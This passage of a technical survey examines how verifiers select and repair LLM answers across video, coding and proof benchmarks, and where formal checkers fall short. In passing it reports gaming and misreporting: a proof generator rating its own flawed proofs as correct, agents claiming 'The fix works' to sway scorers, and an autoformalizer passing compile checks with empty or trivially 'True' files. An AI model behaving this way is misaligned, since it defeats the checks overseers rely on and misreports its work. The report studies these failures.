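lead over the vote = Selection Increment + (accuracy with the candidates withheld − accuracy of the vote)

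A verifier's lead over the vote alone doesn't show whether the candidates helped it, whether it would have beaten the vote without seeing them, or both.

### Five verifiers choosing from the same answers

The 1,837 video questions in the earlier example of selection loss come from Video-Holmes. Coverage on them was 78.8%, while a majority vote over Qwen's eight answers was right on 58.9%.

| Verifier | Alone | Selection Increment | Choosing among candidates | Lead over the vote |
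|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 32.5% | +19.3 | 51.8% | −7.1 |
| InternVL3-8B | 39.7% | +17.6 | 57.3% | −1.6 |
| InternVL3-38B | 47.7% | +10.9 | 58.6% | −0.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.1% | +7.9 | 62.0% | +3.1 |
| Muse | 59.4% | +2.5 | 61.8% | +2.8 |

(Rounding and a few unanswered questions cause small mismatches in the last row.)

The increment shrinks as the verifiers get better at answering alone, while their lead over the vote mostly grows. Phi-3.5-Vision has the largest increment in the table but the worst result. Its picks were less accurate than a random draw from the candidates, which would have been right 55.6% of the time. A random draw tends to land on a common answer because common answers fill more of the pool, and a verifier that overlooks how often each answer appears loses that advantage.

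So the increment can't serve as a measure of quality. A model could ignore the video, guess when it has no candidates and copy the most common answer when it has some. With six options per question, its increment on Video-Holmes would be about 42 points, but it would have no lead over the vote, and all of its accuracy would come from the generator. One verifier in the study came close to this. When Qwen3.5-27B judged its own candidates on TempCompass, it agreed with the vote on 95.1% of questions, so processing the video a second time mostly reproduced the vote.

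The researchers recommend using the increment as an audit, alongside the lead over the vote. Even for that purpose, the model must be tested on picking and solving under the same conditions. On Video-Holmes, Qwen3.5-27B originally had an increment of +28.7 because it scored only 27.7% when solving alone. That score is implausibly low, since 55.6% of the same model's sampled answers were right. A limit of 1,024 tokens had cut its responses short, which hurt solving much more than picking. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its picks matched the vote's accuracy, and the researchers treat the original increment as an upper bound.

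Phi-3.5-Vision had a different handicap, since it received 24 frames per video while the generator received 64. With 64 frames, its deficit grew from 7.1 to 9.6 points.

The positive results on Video-Holmes are less certain than the negative ones. Under candidates-only scoring, GPT-5.6 Sol's lead falls from 3.1 points to 1.8 (p = 0.043), which is not significant after correction for the three comparisons in the same group. Muse's lead isn't significant after correction either. The researchers call the margin under strict scoring "not established", so the best evidence that a strong verifier can select well on this benchmark is only suggestive.

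### A lead that came from solving

The study's largest lead over the vote was on TempCompass, where Muse's picks were right 87.2% of the time and the vote was right 79.2% of the time, a difference of 7.94 percentage points. Those two numbers alone would look like a clear success for verification.

Muse was right 88.3% of the time with the candidates withheld. Its Selection Increment was −1.08, so seeing the candidates did not help it and may have hurt slightly. Candidates-only scoring also cuts the lead to about 4.1 points, so nearly half of the lead came from answers the generator had never proposed. For anyone who can run Muse on these questions, asking it directly is the better option because it avoids the computation needed to generate and read eight candidates.

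Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, report something similar in written mathematics. They took a majority vote over 16 answers from one model and replaced the winning answer whenever at least a set number of a helper model's eight answers agreed on a different one. They tested thresholds from five to eight. The helper never saw the first model's answers, so it contributed only by solving the problems itself.

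On 150 competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model did better at some thresholds with a stronger helper model. But a plain vote over the helper's eight answers was more accurate than the combination at every threshold, and didn't require the weaker model's 16 answers. Combining the two stronger models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-30B, was not shown to improve on Qwen3-30B alone.

Candidates can help a capable verifier. On MLVU-Test, another video benchmark, Muse was right about 68% of the time alone and 74% when choosing among candidates, a gain of 5.7 points. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 11.2 points. Yet neither model beat the vote by a significant margin, with Muse finishing 0.8 points above it and GPT-5.6 Sol 2.0 points below.

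The researchers say they cannot explain this. The vote was right on about 73% of the questions, and the pool contained correct answers to roughly another 14%, so a verifier had considerable room to improve on the vote. Both verifiers were less accurate than the vote when answering alone, but that is not enough to explain the result, because the same was true of GPT-5.6 Sol on Video-Holmes, where it still beat the vote as a verifier.

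### When the vote is already right

No verifier in the study beat the vote when the vote was right more than about 87% of the time. On VRBench, where the vote was right about 91% of the time, Muse finished 3.3 points below it and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 1.6 points below. Both losses were statistically significant. Both verifiers had positive increments of nearly four points there.

This is largely because, when the vote is nearly always right, a verifier has many more right votes to overturn than wrong ones to fix. Out of every 100 VRBench questions, the vote got about 9 wrong, and the candidates included a correct answer for only about 6 of those. A verifier that fixed half of the 6 would gain three questions, but overturning 3.3% of the 91 right votes would cancel that gain. On Video-Holmes, fixing half of the available errors would gain about ten questions per hundred, and the verifier would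 have to overturn 17% of the right votes to cancel it.

However, the room for improvement, measured as the gap between the vote and coverage, did not predict the results across benchmarks. The gap was about 11 points on TempCompass, where Muse won easily, and about 14 on MLVU-Test, where it did not.

The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of a high vote by keeping TempCompass and changing the generator. When Muse wrote the candidates, the vote rose to 87.5% and Muse's lead as a verifier went from +7.9 to −0.4. But Muse was now checking its own answers, and the only other verifier tested on that pool, Qwen3.5-27B, was weaker than Muse. A stronger, unrelated verifier might still have beaten the vote. VRBench is therefore the main evidence for a ceiling, and the researchers describe 87% as an observed boundary, not a calibrated threshold.

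### A preference for early options

Some apparent selection can come from a verifier's tendency to pick options near the top of the list. To measure this tendency, the researchers compared how often a verifier picked option A with how often A was right.

EgoSchema gives the clearest test because its correct answers are spread fairly evenly over five options, with E the most common, so a verifier that favors early options loses accuracy. With 48 frames per video, Phi-3.5-Vision picked A 8.0 percentage points more often than it was correct, and it picked E on only 13.4% of questions although E was correct on 23.4%. The more capable verifiers picked A at most 1.4 points too often.

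On Video-Holmes the preference sloped steadily down the list. Phi-3.5-Vision overpicked A by 4.3 points and underpicked F by 7.5.

The bias depended on the format of the model's reply. Phi-3.5-Vision sometimes used the requested format, the word "Answer" followed by a letter, and sometimes gave only a letter. The formatted replies showed no significant excess of A on any benchmark tested, while the bare letters showed a significant excess on all of them, from 6.7 to 32.4 points. On MLVU-Test, the researchers checked whether A was simply the correct answer more often for the questions that drew bare letters. They gave the same questions to InternVL3-38B, which picked A almost exactly as often as A was correct.

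A scoring script that accepted only formatted replies would have discarded between 22% and 63% of Phi-3.5-Vision's responses, including all the significant evidence of position bias. But position bias doesn't fully explain the model's poor performance, since it scored below the vote whichever replies the researchers counted.

Every benchmark in the study labels its options alphabetically, so the model may prefer the letter A rather than the first position. Telling these apart would require changing the labels while keeping the positions fixed, because shuffling the options would still leave the first one labeled A.

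### Writing new candidates from the verifier's output

Except when they supplied their own answers, all of these verifiers were limited to what the generator had written. Drawing more samples makes it more likely that a correct answer is among them. On Video-Holmes, going from 8 to 16 samples increased coverage from 78.8% to 82.5%, while the vote's accuracy stayed at 59%. Letting the generator zoom, crop and retrieve frames did not increase coverage on 500 EgoSchema questions.

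Tomihari and Ichikawa's *LLM-as-an-Improver*, from September 2026, uses the verifier's findings to write better candidates. Their method, Verify–Repair–Reselect or VRR, works like this:

1. The model writes a list of criteria for the task before it sees any candidate, and adds some fixed ones, such as handling boundary cases.
2. It checks each candidate against the criteria and marks each one satisfied, violated or unknown. For programs, it also sees whether the code compiles and passes the public tests.
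3. If the candidates do badly enough, it writes three more: a repair of the best candidate, a repair of the runner-up and a solution using a new approach.
4. It discards invalid and duplicate candidates, keeps the original winner in contention, and compares the finalists in both orders before choosing.

The comparison method, from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, only selects an answer. A model grades candidates in pairs on a 20-level scale, and the system averages the grades, weighted by the probability the model gives each one, instead of taking the most likely grade. This avoids ties, which affected 27% of comparisons between software-agent attempts when the judge gave whole grades. The system then runs a small tournament between the candidates and selects the one with the best average result.

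Tomihari and Ichikawa tested both methods with two generators on eight programming and reasoning benchmarks. VRR did better in 9 of the 16 settings, tied in 4 and did worse in 3. Most of the differences are small. With Qwen3-32B, the largest gain was 4.0 points, or about eight questions, on a set of graduate-level science questions. The next largest was 2.5 points, or one problem out of 40. They ran each setting once and do not claim statistical significance.

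The most useful results come from sorting the 1,055 programming problems in LiveCodeBench by what the original five candidates contained.

| LiveCodeBench problems | Gemma 4 31B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| At least one of five candidates correct | 938 | 840 |
| All five candidates wrong | 117 | 215 |
| Solved by VRR although all five were wrong | 18 | 7 |
| Missed by VRR although one or more was correct | 18 | 8 |
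| Solved by VRR in total | 938 | 839 |

No method that only selects could have solved any of the 18 or the 7. Coverage limits accuracy when choosing from a fixed pool, but VRR adds to the pool, so its accuracy can in principle exceed the original coverage. With Gemma, the two were equal. Selection loss, usually calculated as coverage minus accuracy, would therefore be zero, even though the system failed on 18 other problems for which it already had a correct program. Selection loss needs to be measured against the expanded pool.

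The same breakdown is a partial ablation because it separates problems that required new candidates from those where selection could have been enough. On problems with both right and wrong candidates, VRR solved four more than the selection-only method with Qwen but four fewer with Gemma, so with Gemma its whole advantage on this benchmark came from new candidates. The comparison does not otherwise isolate the effect of new candidates, because VRR also judges candidates differently. The results also do not show how much each of the three kinds of new candidate contributed.

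One recovered problem shows how repair could help. The task is to merge neighboring numbers in a list to make the largest possible value, where a number can merge into its right neighbor only if it is no larger than that neighbor. For 2, 3, 7, 9, 3 the answer is 21. All five candidates worked from left to right and merged 2, 3 and 7 into 12, which was then too large to merge into the 9. A public test exposed the failure, and the repaired program worked from right to left. Since five independent samples had made the same mistake, a sixth might well have made it too.

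### The control for a repaired answer

VRR gave the model three more attempts, and some of its recoveries might have happened without any feedback. A problem that the generator solves on 5% of attempts has a 77% chance of yielding five wrong candidates. Three fresh attempts would then solve it 14% of the time. If all 117 of Gemma's failures were problems like this, fresh sampling would solve about 17 of them on average, compared with VRR's 18. Many are probably harder, so fresh sampling would recover fewer, but the experiment didn't test this.

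Withholding the candidates, as the Selection Increment requires, is therefore not quite enough here. The control VRR needs is a system that adds the same number of fresh samples to the pool and reselects with the same verifier. At equal computation it should get more than three. With Gemma on LiveCodeBench, writing five candidates took 40 seconds per problem and VRR took another 109, long enough for about 14 more at the same rate. (The researchers warn that these timings are not a controlled comparison.)

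Farmanfarmaian (2026), in *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?*, ran a control of this type on two mathematics competitions. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model read four candidate solutions and wrote a final answer, and in the control it solved the problem again without them. When all four candidates were wrong, the model found the right answer 15.5% of the time after reading them and 27.7% of the time without them. Unrelated solutions of similar length caused much of the same loss, so the long context may be partly responsible. When two or more candidates were right, reading them raised accuracy from 59.7% to 88.7%, but a simple vote reached 96.0%.

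Small programming models show the same pattern. *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model up to eight retries. Its first programs passed 56.6% of tasks. Sampling again from the original prompt raised this to 74.9%, while showing the model its failed program and the test output raised it to only 68.8%. The model did equally well when a bare notice that the program was wrong replaced the test output. Across the three model sizes in the main experiment, models that saw their failed program wrote a nearly identical one in 33% to 68% of retries, compared with 2% to 14% when they did not.

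The penalty had disappeared by 7 billion parameters, and the models in the VRR experiments are more than four times that size. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* tested a model of comparable size, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, on formal proofs, with four attempts at each of 167 difficult theorems. The model proved 18 when shown its failed proof, 40 when also shown the error message, and 45 when shown neither and told to write a correct proof. The error message helped when the model saw its failed proof, but leaving out both worked at least as well.

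Unlike these simpler methods, VRR keeps the original winner, so a bad repair does harm only if the verifier selects it. Even VRR's "new approach" prompt normally includes an earlier candidate, with an instruction to use it only for finding bugs. Leaving that candidate out would be an easy way to test whether including it helps.

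## Trained verifiers in software agents and proof-writing systems

Most tasks so far end in a short answer, so a verifier can be compared against a majority vote. Majority voting rarely works for software patches and written proofs. Two correct fixes for the same bug, for example, usually differ in their text, so a system can't just count matches. It can instead choose among candidates by running tests or a formal proof checker, using a learned scorer, or combining these methods.

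### Tests and a learned scorer on the same patches

In *R2E-Gym*, Jain, Singh and colleagues (2025) built both kinds of verifier for one software agent, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model fine-tuned on successful attempts by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The agent resolved 34.4% of issues in one attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real GitHub issues with hidden tests that check whether a patch works.

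For the test-running verifier, the team fine-tuned another copy of the 32-billion-parameter base model on 2,203 records of Claude writing tests. The resulting testing agent explores the repository and writes a script of ten tests for the reported bug. The verifier keeps the patches that do best on the repository's existing tests (regression tests), then counts how many of the new tests each remaining patch passes.

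To build the learned scorer, the team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family on 5,700 trajectories, half of them successful. A trajectory is the full record of an attempt, with the agent's comments, its commands and their output. The scorer reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch without running any code, then gives a yes-or-no verdict, and the probability of "yes" is the score.

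The combined system keeps the patches with the highest learned scores, then ranks them by the sum of tests passed and learned score. Every method in the next table except the single attempt chose from the same 26 attempts per issue.

| Method of selection | Issues resolved |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 34.4% |
| Learned scorer alone | 42.8% |
| Test-running verifier alone | 43.7% |
| Scorer with regression tests only | 47.4% |
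| Scorer with regression tests and another system's generated tests | 48.8% |
| Scorer with the full test-running verifier | 51.0% |
| Coverage | 64.4% |

Removing the learned scorer lowers performance by 7.3 points, compared with 8.2 for removing the tests. Regression tests already in the repository account for more than half of the tests' contribution. Adding the trained testing agent's tests to these raises performance by 3.6 points, compared with 1.4 for tests from Agentless, an earlier system that prompts a model to write tests without exploring the repository.

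The scorer helps largely by breaking ties. Test counts are whole numbers and the learned score lies between 0 and 1, so without the initial filter the score can only decide between patches that pass the same number of tests. Without that filter, the system still resolved 49.8% of issues, 6.1 percentage points more than with the tests alone. Ties are common because the generated tests are weak. For most of the issues the team examined, fewer than a fifth of the tests separated the best correct patch from the best incorrect one. Many tests failed to reproduce the bug, or failed even on the correct patch. For a few issues, up to 10% of the tests passed an incorrect patch and failed the correct one.

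*R2E-Gym* also trained the scorer's 14-billion-parameter base model as an agent, a control that most studies of trained scorers lack. That agent resolved only 26.8% of issues, yet the scorer built from the same base model raised the larger agent's result by more than eight points, so the gain is hard to attribute to the scorer being the better solver.

The team compared two ways of adding five runs. Raising the number of patch attempts from 16 to 21 increased the combined system's result from 47.6% to 48.4%. Keeping 16 attempts and adding five runs of the testing agent, which usually take less compute, increased it to 49.3%. There is no full comparison at matched compute.

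### Leaving out the agent's commentary

When a scorer is given the whole trajectory, its input includes the agent's assessment of its own work. To test how much this matters, Jain and colleagues trained more scorers with parts of the input removed and used them to score the same pool.

| Scorer's input | Correct yes/no verdicts | Issues resolved, best of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch and full trajectory | 71.8% | 42.8% |
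| Agent's commentary left out | 68.8% | 41.4% |
| Patch only | 68.0% | 37.6% |

The team concludes that scorers rely heavily on commentary, which can mislead them. Leaving out the commentary accounts for 3.1 of the 3.8 points lost in verdict accuracy, which supports this conclusion, but only 1.4 of the 5.2 points lost in issues resolved. The commands and their output mattered more for choosing a patch. It is reasonable for a scorer to read these, since they may include results of tests the agent ran itself.

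The team also retrained the scorer for each input, whereas the studies of missing questions and wrong prompts changed the input to an already trained model. Retraining measures how useful the commentary is to a scorer that can learn to work without it, but not how much the original scorer relied on it. A direct test would be to insert confident comments into failed trajectories and see whether the original scorer's choices changed.

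As further evidence, the team shows that when the scorer approved one incorrect patch, it attended most to the agent's own claims of success, such as "The fix works." This is suggestive, but attention shows which text the model weighted internally, and changing that text might not have changed the verdict.

### Patch verifiers in 2026

Agents have since become much stronger, which leaves a selector less room to improve results. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* took one attempt at each SWE-bench Verified issue from each of three models. The average success rate was 76.1%, and at least one of the three attempts succeeded on 84.4% of issues. The patches chosen by a prompted model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, resolved 78.2%. Always using the best of the three models would have resolved 76.8%, so selection resolved seven more issues out of 500.

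Trained patch verifiers may now matter more for training agents than for choosing their final patches. Running tests during training requires a working copy of every repository with all its dependencies, which is hard to set up and often impossible. In *Dockerless*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter verifier to replace those tests. It reads the issue, a candidate patch and a reference patch known to be correct, then writes two to four questions, such as whether the failing code ever calls the changed function. Copies of the model search the repository for answers without executing the patch, and the verifier then scores the patch. To create training data, the team had a stronger model follow the same procedure on 3,700 issues and kept the examples whose verdict matched the real test results.

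On 500 trajectories from SWE-bench Verified, Dockerless ranked the correct patch above the incorrect one in 81.0% of pairs, compared with 64.3% for the scorer from *R2E-Gym*, 66.7% for the best earlier trained verifier (from a project called DeepSWE) and 75.9% for GPT-5.4, prompted as a judge. Some of the lead over earlier trained verifiers may come from the reference patch, which the *R2E-Gym* scorer was not designed to use. The reference patch also limits where Dockerless is useful, because one exists for the already-fixed issues in training data but not for a developer's open bug.

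The more informative experiments replace one training signal with another. All of these agents started from Qwen3.5-9B, the last three from the version fine-tuned on trajectories that Dockerless selected.

| Training | SWE-bench Verified | Multilingual | Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6% | 41.3% | 32.3% |
| Fine-tuning on all 16,000 trajectories | 58.8% | 41.3% | 31.9% |
| Fine-tuning on a random 4,000 | 58.2% | 44.3% | 32.0% |
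| Fine-tuning on the 4,000 that Dockerless scored highest | 60.6% | 47.7% | 35.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewards from the DeepSWE verifier | 60.6% | 47.3% | 34.1% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewards from Dockerless | 62.0% | 50.0% | 35.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning, rewards from tests | 62.4% | 51.3% | 35.7% |

With the amount of data fixed, selecting by score instead of at random added 2.4, 3.4 and 3.3 points. Selection is the only difference between those two rows, so this is the cleanest evidence that the verifier's judgments were useful. In reinforcement learning, rewards from the weaker DeepSWE verifier brought no improvement. Rewards from Dockerless added 1.4 points on SWE-bench Verified (again seven issues), 2.3 points on a second benchmark and nothing on the third. These modest gains were slightly smaller than those from real tests. In the run with tests, the agent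 could also work inside a functioning copy of each repository, so that run's small advantage may not come from the reward.

### Training a verifier for written proofs

For proofs in ordinary mathematical language, there are no tests to run. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a verifier to grade them. They collected 17,503 competition problems that ask for proofs and had a DeepSeek model write solutions. Mathematicians scored a sample of these 1 if complete and rigorous, 0.5 if sound with minor errors or gaps, and 0 if fundamentally flawed. The verifier writes an analysis listing any problems it finds, then gives a score s′. If the expert's score is s, its reward in reinforcement learning is

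reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|)

where the format term is 1 if the response follows the required layout and 0 otherwise.

With this reward, a verifier that correctly scores a flawed proof 0 gets the full amount even if every error it lists is imaginary. A proof writer using those criticisms would then be fixing things that were never wrong. The team therefore had experts grade the verifier's analyses and trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to predict those grades. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade, so that invented errors lowered the reward. On held-out proofs, the average grade of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the scores stayed as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier assigned those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so expert grades for the new analyses would be stronger evidence.

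The verifier then becomes the reward for training a proof generator, which has to write a proof and grade it. The team added the self-grading because the generator, asked to do both at once, tended to call its proofs correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. For a response in the right format,

reward = 0.76 × (verifier's score for the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-grade) × (meta-verifier's grade for the self-analysis)

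A generator that writes a worthless proof gets a reward of 0.24 if it rates the proof as worthless and analyzes it well, but 0 if it rates the proof as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment gets 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix errors before answering.

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to spot, so the verifier needed new training data. The team sampled many analyses of each new proof and used the meta-verifier to check those that reported errors. If the meta-verifier confirmed enough of the analyses with the lowest score, the proof received that score. If it confirmed none of the reported errors, the proof received a 1. This procedure replaced human labeling in the last two rounds of training.

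The generator and verifier are only partly separate. In each round, the generator started from the verifier's weights, and from the second round on, the verifier started from a model that could both write and check proofs. The final system is a single model that does both.

### The search, and how much of it is verification

For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 analyses of each. It keeps the 64 proofs with the best average scores and pairs each with eight analyses, preferring those that report errors. It then writes a revised proof for every pair. It repeats this up to 16 times, stopping early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

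Human experts graded the system's final proofs. It solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. These grades don't depend on the system's own verifier, so they are good evidence for the system as a whole, but they are little help in judging how much the verifier contributed. The search can produce about 8,000 revised proofs for one problem over sixteen rounds, and the experiments don't include a search of that size without the verifier, with random selection, or with an untrained judge.

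The closest thing to an ablation is a test on 31 problems from the 2024 Olympiad shortlist. Shao and colleagues ran 32 independent threads per problem, each of which wrote a proof and revised it up to seven times. The proof the generator scored highest was considerably better than the average proof across threads. Both figures come from the same threads, so the number of samples cannot explain the difference. But the team's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had learned to predict that verifier's scores. If both fail to detect a certain kind of gap, selecting proofs with that gap would count as a success.

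Proofs also improved on average as the limit on revisions rose, but each revision takes additional computation. The team did not compare revising a proof with writing a fresh one. In smaller systems, a fresh attempt often did better than a revision.

Passing 64 checks is a demanding test for a single proof, but a weaker one when the system searches through many proofs. Suppose each check has an independent 10% chance of noticing a subtle flaw. A proof with that flaw passes all 64 checks with probability 0.9^64, or 0.12%, so about nine of 8,000 such proofs would pass. The experts' grades suggest that flawed proofs rarely passed in these competitions, but on an open research problem the system might produce thousands of flawed proofs and no correct one.

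### Later proof verifiers

Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe a similar combination of generation and verification in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*. Their system used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, two of them with extra training, to write, check and revise proofs, and a separate stage selected the final ones. It scored 30 out of 42 at the 2026 Olympiad, which earned a gold medal. As with DeepSeek's results, the score measures all the parts together, so it doesn't show how much verification contributed.

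A clearer ablation concerns OSVerify, a system in which one component proposes errors in a proof and another, the validator, judges whether they are real. These roles are similar to those of DeepSeek's verifier and meta-verifier. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports the share of invalid proofs that each method caught while wrongly rejecting at most 5% of valid ones. All the methods used gpt-oss-120b as the underlying model.

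| Method | Putnam100 | Hard2Verify | FirstProof-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judgment | 0% | 54.4% | 0% |
| Vote over 16 judgments | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify, untrained validator | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, trained validator | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

OSVerify also beat voting at every matched token budget, so its lead does not come from using more computation. Most of the improvement comes from separating the two jobs, which required no training. With training, the validator caught about 11 more of the 58 invalid proofs in Putnam100, two or three more of the 59 in FirstProof-Eval, and slightly fewer in Hard2Verify. Training more clearly improved efficiency, since the trained validator matched the untrained one's results with about a quarter of the computation.

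The exact percentages are sensitive to individual proofs. FirstProof-Eval has 35 valid proofs, so the 5% limit allows a method to reject only one of them, and a single unusual proof can determine how strict the method may be. The limit probably also explains the zeros, because a judge that gives one yes-or-no verdict cannot be made more lenient. If it rejects two valid proofs, it can meet the limit only by accepting every proof, including the invalid ones.

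Other researchers use an exact checker to train a learned one. Lean is a programming language for writing formal mathematics, and its kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof. *LeanPRM* (2026) used Lean to label the steps of 10,634 proofs written in ordinary language and trained verifiers on the labels. Once trained, the verifiers don't need Lean. They beat verifiers trained by the same recipe on PRM800K's human labels on four of five benchmarks, and also selected better proofs. However, the two datasets differ in material as well as labels, because PRM800K contains solutions to problems with final answers and the new data consists of proofs. Training on the same proofs with labels from a language model would isolate the effect of Lean's labels, and the researchers acknowledge that they lack this control.

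Systems can also save time by using a learned model in place of Lean. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (2026) describes two models in sequence, a quick one that discards unpromising proofs and a slower one that predicts Lean's feedback on the rest. A proof must pass both, so the slower model can remove false positives but cannot recover a valid proof that the quick one has discarded. If each model independently accepted 90% of valid proofs and 20% of invalid ones, the pair would accept 81% and 4%. Losing some valid proofs to reject more invalid ones is worthwhile when a system has plenty of candidates, but not when correct proofs are rare.

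*VeriLogic* (2026) includes a random-reward control in its tests on logic puzzles and arguments. It translates problems into formal logic, trains Qwen3-8B on them by reinforcement learning, and lets the model revise its answers using feedback from Lean. Average accuracy over six datasets started at 80.7% and rose to 90.0% with translation. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised it to 92.7% with real rewards and 91.9% with random ones, so only 0.8 of the 2.7 points gained depended on the rewards being right. A more detailed reward reached 93.7%, and adding Lean's feedback to that reached 96.5%. This last step is the largest gain from verification here, although part of it may come from having another attempt. None of the other proof results above has a random-reward control, so some of the gains credited to a trained verifier's rewards could also have occurred with random rewards.

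### Re-selecting afterwards and running the search again

The verifiers in *R2E-Gym* never influence the attempts, so removing one is easy. Choosing again from the stored patches without that verifier gives the same result as running the system without it. In DeepSeek's search, the verifier's scores and criticisms influence every later proof, so choosing again from the final pool without them would miss most of the verifier's effect.

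Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, ran into this problem with an agent that designs machine-learning models. The agent chooses input features and a type of model, for example to predict credit risk, and explains its choices. The verifier is a procedure, not a trained network. If the agent claims that a feature is important, the verifier removes the feature, retrains the model and measures the loss in accuracy. The search maximizes

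accuracy + weight × average loss over the agent's claims

To measure the verifier's influence, the team selected the best of the 16 to 19 designs from each run twice, once with the second term and once without it. The selection flip rate is the share of runs in which the choice changed. Each condition has 18 runs, three on each of six tasks.

| Condition | Runs where the choice changed | Average accuracy given up, in points |
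|---|---|---|
| Normal settings | 5 of 18 | 0.0 |
| Agent with extra tools but no access to the verifier | 4 of 18 | 0.2 |
| The same agent, able to query the verifier | 3 of 18 | 0.0 |
| Fixed weight of 0.12 | 6 of 18 | 0.3 |
| Fixed weight of 1 | 10 of 18 | 1.1 |
| Fixed weight of 5 | 14 of 18 | 3.4 |
| Fixed weight of 20 | 13 of 18 | 3.6 |

Under normal settings, the term only broke ties between equally accurate designs. With large weights, it changed most of the final choices and made some of them much less accurate, by up to 21 points. The rates are imprecise. Even if the 18 runs were independent, 4 of 18 would be compatible with a true rate from about 6% to 48%.

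Lee and colleagues point out that the flip rate describes only the designs the search produced. Suppose an early verifier score steers the agent toward one type of model, and every later design is of that type. Removing the verifier's term at the end might then leave the choice unchanged, giving a flip rate of zero, even though a search without the verifier would have produced different designs. The flip rate can also overstate the verifier's effect, because a changed choice might not matter if a fresh search would have found an equally good design.

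The team ran searches with and without the verifier term under normal settings, and on one task the results differed widely from those of re-selection, which had found no loss of accuracy. On that task, a set of online product descriptions, designs from searches with the verifier averaged 67.5% accuracy on held-out data, compared with 79.4% for designs from searches without it. This is only one task with three runs per condition, and on most of the others the difference was within the usual variation.

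Re-running is the better experiment, but it is noisier. When the team repeated one condition with identical settings, average accuracy on a task varied by up to 4.8 points. Re-selection avoids this noise because it compares two choices from the same list. It also takes little compute, so it is still a useful way to check whether a verifier directly affected the final decision.

When the agent could use the verifier before committing to a design, the share of its claims that passed the check on the credit task rose from 40% to 50%, but the verifier's score on held-out data fell by half. The agent may have been keeping claims that passed by chance. Part of the fall could be an artifact of the scoring rules, which treat designs with few features differently.

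### What an exact checker leaves open

A formal proof checker makes learned verifiers unnecessary for checking the steps of a formal proof. *Does a Trivially True Predicate Invalidate a Kernel-Checked Proof?* (2026), an audit of a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, distinguishes whether the statement follows from the axioms, whether the checking software works correctly, and whether the formal statement means what people intended. Acceptance by a sound kernel settles the first question and independent checkers help with the second, but neither helps with the third.

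*Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) uses a toy example to show how a correct proof can mislead. If a library defines "IsPrime" to mean a prime number greater than 3, Lean will correctly prove that every number satisfying "IsPrime" leaves a remainder of 1 or 5 when divided by 6. A reader who assumes "IsPrime" covers all primes will wrongly conclude that the result also holds for 2 and 3.

Automatic translation into Lean adds cruder failures. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes a system that counted a translation as successful if the file compiled, so an empty file passed. After the developers added a check for that, the system produced a file that defined the central concept as "True". After another check, it wrote a correct definition but left out the theorem, and a later file contained only half of the statement. Each new rule missed the next failure because checking a file's form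 cannot establish what the file means.

Better systems mistranslate fewer statements, but the kernel still accepts proofs of the mistranslated ones. *Paper2Lean* (2026) translated and proved 494 statements from 20 research papers, and experts judged 473 of them (95.7%) faithful to the source. Lean accepted complete proofs of the other 21. Mathematicians also make these mistakes. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), they formalized and reviewed results from 50 papers by hand. AI models then audited the formalizations and found errors in those from 11 of the papers.

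The risk is greatest when the original argument is wrong, which is when a verifier should object. *LeanSide* (2026) translates students' proof steps into Lean to check them. Experts judged that 18 of 1,038 correct steps (2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (19%) were translated unfaithfully. In 12 cases, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the Lean version would not compile. The translating model revised it until it compiled, silently correcting the student's mistake. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives a similar example with a whole proof. A wrong argument for a true theorem became a different, correct proof in Lean, so Lean's approval did not show whether the original argument was correct.

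The same gap exists in software. *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose formal specification requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so a proof that it is correct would be valid. *SWE-Proof* (2026), which attaches machine-checked proofs to fixes for real software issues, relies on audits to confirm that its axioms are sound and that the program in the proof matches the patch that runs. A panel of language models audits the specifications, and the paper describes their verdicts as evidence and not proof.

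Learned verifiers are therefore used for a different task, comparing the formal statement with the original. In *FaithSieve* (2026), a model scores whether a Lean statement keeps the same objects, assumptions and direction of implication as the proof step it represents. A high average score cannot make up for a critical failure such as proving the converse. To keep its models from seeing what they expect, *claimcheck* has one of them describe the specification in plain English without access to the original requirement, so the description cannot rely on what the specification was supposed to say.

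When a trusted formal version of the statement already exists, a system can instead require a proof that the new version is equivalent to it. *SemantEq* (2026) points out that any two true theorems are logically equivalent, and a prover can show this by proving each one separately, without using the other. A stronger prover can do this for more pairs, so it produces more false matches in a system that accepts every valid equivalence proof. *SemantEq* therefore restricts which equivalence proofs count.
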